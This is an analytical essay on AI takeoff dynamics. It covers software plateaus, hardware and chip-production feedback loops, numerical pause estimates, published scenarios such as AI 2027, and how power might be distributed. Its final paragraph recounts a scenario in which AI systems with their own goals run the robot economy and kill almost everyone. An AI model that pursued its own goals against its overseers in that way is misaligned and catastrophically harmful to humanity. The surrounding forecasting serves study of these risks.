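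If software alone cannot sustain acceleration, Forethought's odds imply about a 50% chance that software and chip technology together can, and about an 80% chance that all three loops can. Adding chip technology shouldn't prevent acceleration that software can sustain by itself, so the 75% for the combination includes the whole 50% for software. The other 25 points must come from the half of cases in which software alone fails.

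These chances apply when the software loop's returns are too low for it to accelerate alone, but it still contributes something. After software had reached a ceiling, any acceleration would have to come from the two hardware loops. Forethought gives no combined figure for that case. If chip production alone has an 80% chance and chip technology doesn't hinder it, the combined chance is at least 80%, but these odds apply only if AI and robots already do all the work of making chips.

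The odds and the innovation network agree, but this is weaker support than two independent studies would provide, because Tom Davidson helped write both and both rely on an r of about 5 for hardware. Cunningham and colleagues say that work remains to add a separate hardware sector to their model and to estimate how strong the economic feedback is.

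## What would happen between a software plateau and a hardware-driven acceleration?

AI would keep improving after a software plateau because companies would keep buying chips, but possibly more slowly than now. If software had reached a ceiling, effective compute would grow about 3.3-fold a year at the recent pace of chip purchases, instead of tenfold. This slower period would last until AI's work on chip technology and production made progress accelerate again. It could last for years or be too short to notice.

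### Gradual, bumpy and rapid

Forethought describes three courses that it considers fairly plausible.

In the gradual course, there is no software intelligence explosion, because software and chip technology together are too weak to sustain acceleration. Acceleration begins only when AI and robots also make the chips. Progress is at first about as fast as it was between 2020 and 2024, because new factories take years to build. It then speeds up until doublings take months or less. This course requires low returns to software and chip research, and limits on chip production high enough to allow a long acceleration. Forethought gives a 75% chance that software and chip technology together can sustain acceleration, and a 90% chance that all three loops can, which implies a chance of about 15% for this case, leaving aside human obstacles.

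AI could still become very powerful without a software explosion. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses an eight-parameter model to extend current rates of compute growth and algorithmic progress. In the median forecast, AI does over 99% of AI research by late 2032. In most simulations, AI efficiency increases by a factor of between a thousand and ten million by 2035.

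In the bumpy course, software progress explodes but slows down after about three orders of magnitude of improvement, or roughly one jump the size of GPT-3 to GPT-4 by Forethought's conversion. The hardware loops start later and somewhat slowly, but eventually become extremely fast. This course requires that returns to software research start high and then fall, or that software progress runs into a ceiling or a shortage early. It also requires the hardware lags to stay long, because one such jump isn't enough to shorten them much.

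In the rapid course, software improves by at least six orders of magnitude within months. The resulting AI shortens the hardware lags enough that chip technology and production become the main drivers of progress before anyone notices software slowing down. This requires high returns, a distant software ceiling and lags that superhuman AI can shorten.

A modest difference in returns could determine whether the course is bumpy or rapid. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that r falls in a straight line to zero at a ceiling 13 orders of magnitude away, and that λ is 0.7. If r starts at 1.3, software accelerates for three orders of magnitude and the pace less than doubles. If r starts just under 1.9, software accelerates for six orders of magnitude and the pace rises about 15-fold. Both values are well within Davidson and Houlden's range for r, 0.4 to 3.6.

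The three courses also leave out a case in which software alone can't sustain acceleration but software and chip technology together can. This case has about a 25% chance by Forethought's odds. It would look like the gradual course but could begin sooner, since it needs no new factories.

### How long the pause would last

The pause ends when enough AI-improved hardware is in use to speed up progress. Its length therefore depends on when AI becomes able to do hardware work and how long the results take to reach data centres.

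Suppose a software explosion lasts 12 months and AI learns to design better chips halfway through. If designing, making and installing enough of those chips takes 18 months, they arrive a year after software has slowed. If AI cuts that time to six months, they arrive just as software slows, and there is no pause. But if AI can't do chip research until two years after the plateau, and the chips still take 18 months, the pause lasts three and a half years.

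A faster software explosion could lengthen the pause, because hardware has less time to catch up. If everything else in the example happened in four months instead of 12, but the chips still took 18 months, the pause would last 16 months instead of 12. A rapid explosion would avoid the pause only if AI shortened the hardware lags to the same few months in which software improves, or if software progress slowed gradually enough to continue until the new chips arrived.

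Forethought expects that as quick software improvements run out, companies would move their AI researchers to whatever has the next-shortest lag, such as chip designs that existing production lines can make. Hardware work would then start before software had fully levelled off, which would shorten the pause. But AI produced by a software explosion might know little about chip manufacturing, and the pause would be longer for a company that waited until the plateau to gather that knowledge from outside specialists.

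AI could speed up physical work before good robots exist. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) suggests that workers could wear phones with cameras and microphones so that AI could watch them work and give each one specific advice. It estimates that this could raise physical output about tenfold. Individual workers would become about twice as productive, better management would raise output another threefold, and people leaving office jobs would double the number of manual workers.

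The gain in chipmaking would probably be much smaller, because the factor of three comes from comparing average firms with top firms, and some of the world's best manufacturers already make the most advanced chips. Building the factories uses more ordinary construction labour, so AI direction might help more there.

Robots would take longer. Once a company has trained an AI system, it can run millions of copies, but Forethought expects the first few million capable humanoid robots to take years to produce. The number of robots in the world took six years to double most recently. Forethought tentatively estimates that it could double in about a year with abundant AI labour and today's physical technology. One of its methods starts from US manufacturing, which each year produces about half the value of the equipment and buildings it uses. That suggests a doubling time of two years, which AI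 could shorten by improving management.

### An example with numbers

Suppose software has reached a ceiling after a bumpy explosion, and the stock of chips grows 2.5-fold a year. The stock has recently grown 3.3-fold a year, but AI companies' revenue might grow more slowly once their software stops improving, leaving them less to spend on chips. Effective compute would then take about seven and a half years to grow another 1,000-fold, as much as software gained during the explosion. With 3.3-fold growth, it would take just under six years.

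Now suppose that AI's work on hardware makes each doubling of the stock take 20% less time than the last. The first doubling still takes about nine months, but the next takes just over seven, and growing by all three orders of magnitude takes about 3.4 years.

The 20% is in line with Forethought's estimates for robots. It expects the number of robots to double between one and five times before their growth rate doubles. If the growth rate takes three doublings to double, each doubling is about 20% shorter than the last. The wait in the example falls to 1.5 years if it takes only one doubling, and is 4.4 years if it takes five. Forethought based its range on how quickly costs have fallen in industries such as chemicals and energy, so the range may not apply to advanced chips.

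The figure of 3.4 years also doesn't account for the minimum time a round of hardware improvement takes. By the end, the stock of chips is doubling in about five weeks, while manufacturers now need months to print a useful number of chips. If no doubling could take less than six months, the three orders of magnitude would take about 5.3 years. If the hardware loops had no effect for the first three years, the three orders of magnitude would take 5.8 years even without that minimum.

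### What new chips would do to software

The example assumes that software stays at its ceiling. If software progress had instead stalled because researchers couldn't run enough experiments, new chips would restart it, unless the company used them all for a larger flagship model. AI researchers might have a backlog of untested ideas, and any that worked would make both the old and new chips more useful.

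Once software reached its ceiling, more chips of the same kind wouldn't improve it. But the best possible program depends on the machine it runs on, so a new kind of chip, such as one that moved data differently, might give software researchers room for improvement again. They would have to wait for the new chips before adapting their algorithms.

If returns had faded, new chips would help software only a little. The table shows how many years effective compute would take to grow 1,000-fold in each case. Chips start by growing 2.5-fold a year, and in the cases where they accelerate, each doubling takes 20% less time than the last. The table leaves out the minimum time a doubling can take and any delay before software responds to new chips.

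| Why software levelled off | Chips never accelerate | Chips accelerate after three years | Chips accelerate immediately |
|---|---|---|---|
| It reached a ceiling | 7.5 | 5.8 | 3.4 |
| Returns faded (r = 0.3) | 5.3 | 4.9 | 3.0 |
| Compute for experiments was short (r = 1) | 3.8 | 3.8 | 2.5 |

If a shortage of compute causes the plateau, software doubles each time the stock of chips doubles, so ordinary investment alone reaches the same point in 3.8 years. That is almost as fast as when software hits a ceiling and hardware acceleration starts immediately. The cause of the plateau can therefore matter as much as the strength of the hardware feedback loops.

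### How to tell the causes apart

Before new chips arrived, a company could look for the cause of the plateau by moving some chips from serving customers to research. It could give one research team twice as much compute for experiments and another twice as many AI researchers, then compare both with a team that got nothing extra.

| Cause of the plateau | Twice the experiments | Twice the AI researchers | Eventual gain in effective compute from doubling all chips |
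|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | No faster | No faster | 2 times |
| Faded returns (r = 0.3) | Somewhat faster | Somewhat faster | 2.7 times |
| Shortage of compute (r = 1) | Up to twice as fast | No faster | 4 times |
| Shortage of human work | No faster | No faster | 2 times, until someone does the missing work |

The test can't distinguish a ceiling from a shortage of human work, but other signs could. If people were the bottleneck, tasks would pile up waiting for their decisions, and hiring more of them would help. If software had reached a ceiling, companies that used different methods would have about equally efficient software. But that similarity could also mean they had all reached the limits of neural networks, rather than of software in general.

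Outsiders would have much less information. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* suggests that AI companies probably wouldn't release many new models during an intelligence explosion, because they would rather use their resources to speed up progress. The public might then learn about both the explosion and the plateau late.

Public measures of capability would keep rising. If software stopped improving and training compute grew 3.3-fold a year, the Epoch Capabilities Index would still rise by about eight points a year, assuming it gained as much per doubling of compute as it has in the past. It has recently risen by about 14 points a year. Outsiders could mistake the change for a mild slowdown with no particular cause, and they would need to know how much compute went into each model to see that software had stopped contributing.

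Spending and prices would help show when the hardware loops had started. If companies spent twice as much on chips and got twice as much computing power, the extra spending would be enough to explain the growth. Computing power per dollar has been doubling about every two years, according to Forethought. If it began doubling every six months, or if companies built new chip factories in months, AI's work on hardware would be a more likely explanation.

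### From software to industry in published scenarios

*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, comes closest to the rapid course. In September 2027, a fictional American company runs 300,000 copies of an AI system, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person. A shortage of compute for experiments limits algorithmic progress to about 50 times its previous rate, and research will soon reach the limits of the system's design. But within two months the AI has designed a quite different successor, so software never visibly levels off.

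In the ending where the company doesn't slow down, superintelligence arrives in December 2027. By mid-2028, the United States and China have set up special economic zones without the usual regulations, where AI instructs human workers through phones and augmented-reality glasses. Most of the new manufacturing capacity goes into building more capacity. By the end of the year, the zones make a million robots a month, and the robot economy could double in about a year even without outside trade.

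Industry is therefore only about a year behind software. This short gap depends on AI finding a new design just as the old one reaches its limits, and on governments waiving regulations almost immediately. If the new design had taken five years to find, the same scenario would have followed the bumpy course. Situational Awareness' *From AGI to Superintelligence*, another early scenario, describes a similar sequence in which superintelligence soon solves robotics and an industrial explosion follows.

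The project's later forecasting model, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), is more compatible with a plateau. It focuses on "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. In the model's median case, once AI does all the research, each doubling of the research speed-up takes 20% longer than the last if only research taste improves. The doublings get faster in 38% of simulations. In some simulations, the explosion fizzles out and AI reaches superintelligence only after the company has added more compute.

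The model includes growth in a company's compute but not AI's effect on chip research, chip production or the wider economy. Eli Lifland, one of its authors, uses his judgement to adjust for this. He raises the chance that superintelligence arrives within three years of the full automation of coding from the model's 43% to 60%, partly because hardware and economic automation could help if software alone didn't accelerate. For arrival within one year, he raises it only from 26% to 30%. This fits the view that hardware matters mainly after the first year, though he also expects AI to find research that needs less compute.

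His co-author Daniel Kokotajlo suggests that if powerful AI arrives later, progress could then be extremely fast because so much compute will have piled up. A long software plateau could have the same effect, because if researchers eventually found a new approach, they would have many more chips to run it on.

These figures may be out of date. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project published an update titled *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*.

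Governments could also impose a plateau. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a recommendation rather than a forecast, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. A reader commenting on the scenario says its AI progress comes mostly from compute, with algorithmic progress deliberately held back. Unlike a technical limit, a political one could end suddenly, and software could then improve very quickly on all the chips built in the meantime. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the plan is meant to prevent this by giving each side kill switches for the other's newer chips, to use if the deal breaks down.

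### Who would hold power

Forethought expects power during a software explosion to belong to whoever starts with the most chips and the best algorithms. Most AI chips are in the United States, so the explosion would most likely happen there, and a single company could pull far ahead. In *AI 2027*, the leading American company has 20% of the world's compute and its Chinese rival has 10%. The rival's research goes about half as fast, mainly because it has less compute.

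If progress depends on better chips, companies in the semiconductor supply chain gain indirect influence. The United States would then need Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. If progress also depends on making many more chips, power spreads to owners of mines, power plants and construction companies. Forethought thinks China and the Gulf states could play a large part, because they can expand their industry quickly and regulate it less. It expects authoritarian countries to have a general advantage here.

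The gradual course would therefore spread power most widely. In the bumpy course, a company could come out of the software explosion far ahead but still need other companies' factories to go further. The pause would also give rivals time to develop or steal equally good software. If software had stopped improving because it reached a ceiling, a company with twice as many chips as an equally skilled rival would have only twice the effective compute. If it had stopped because of a shortage of compute, the same company could eventually have four times as much effective compute as its rival. In the rapid course, suppliers and rivals would have very little time to use their bargaining power.

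The claim that industrial growth spreads power is doubtful. *The Industrial Explosion*, also from Forethought, warns that a nation that leads in AI and robotics could quickly gain a decisive economic and military advantage. A head start becomes more valuable as growth speeds up. If two otherwise identical robot economies double every year, the one that starts six months earlier will be about 40% larger. If they double every month, it will be 64 times as large. Even if many countries take part in the early stages, one could end up dominating the rest.

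Owning an essential factory might not give a company lasting power, either. A superintelligent AI might find a way to make chips without it, or a government could take control of it. In *AI 2027*, American officials plan to give the leading company its competitors' data centres if the country's lead is in danger, which would raise the company's share of the world's compute from 20% to 50%.

Forethought's account also assumes that owners control their AI. In the same ending of *AI 2027*, people still formally own the companies and run the governments, but AI systems with their own goals manage the robot economy. The zones make early investors trillionaires by late 2029, but the AI systems kill almost everyone in 2030.
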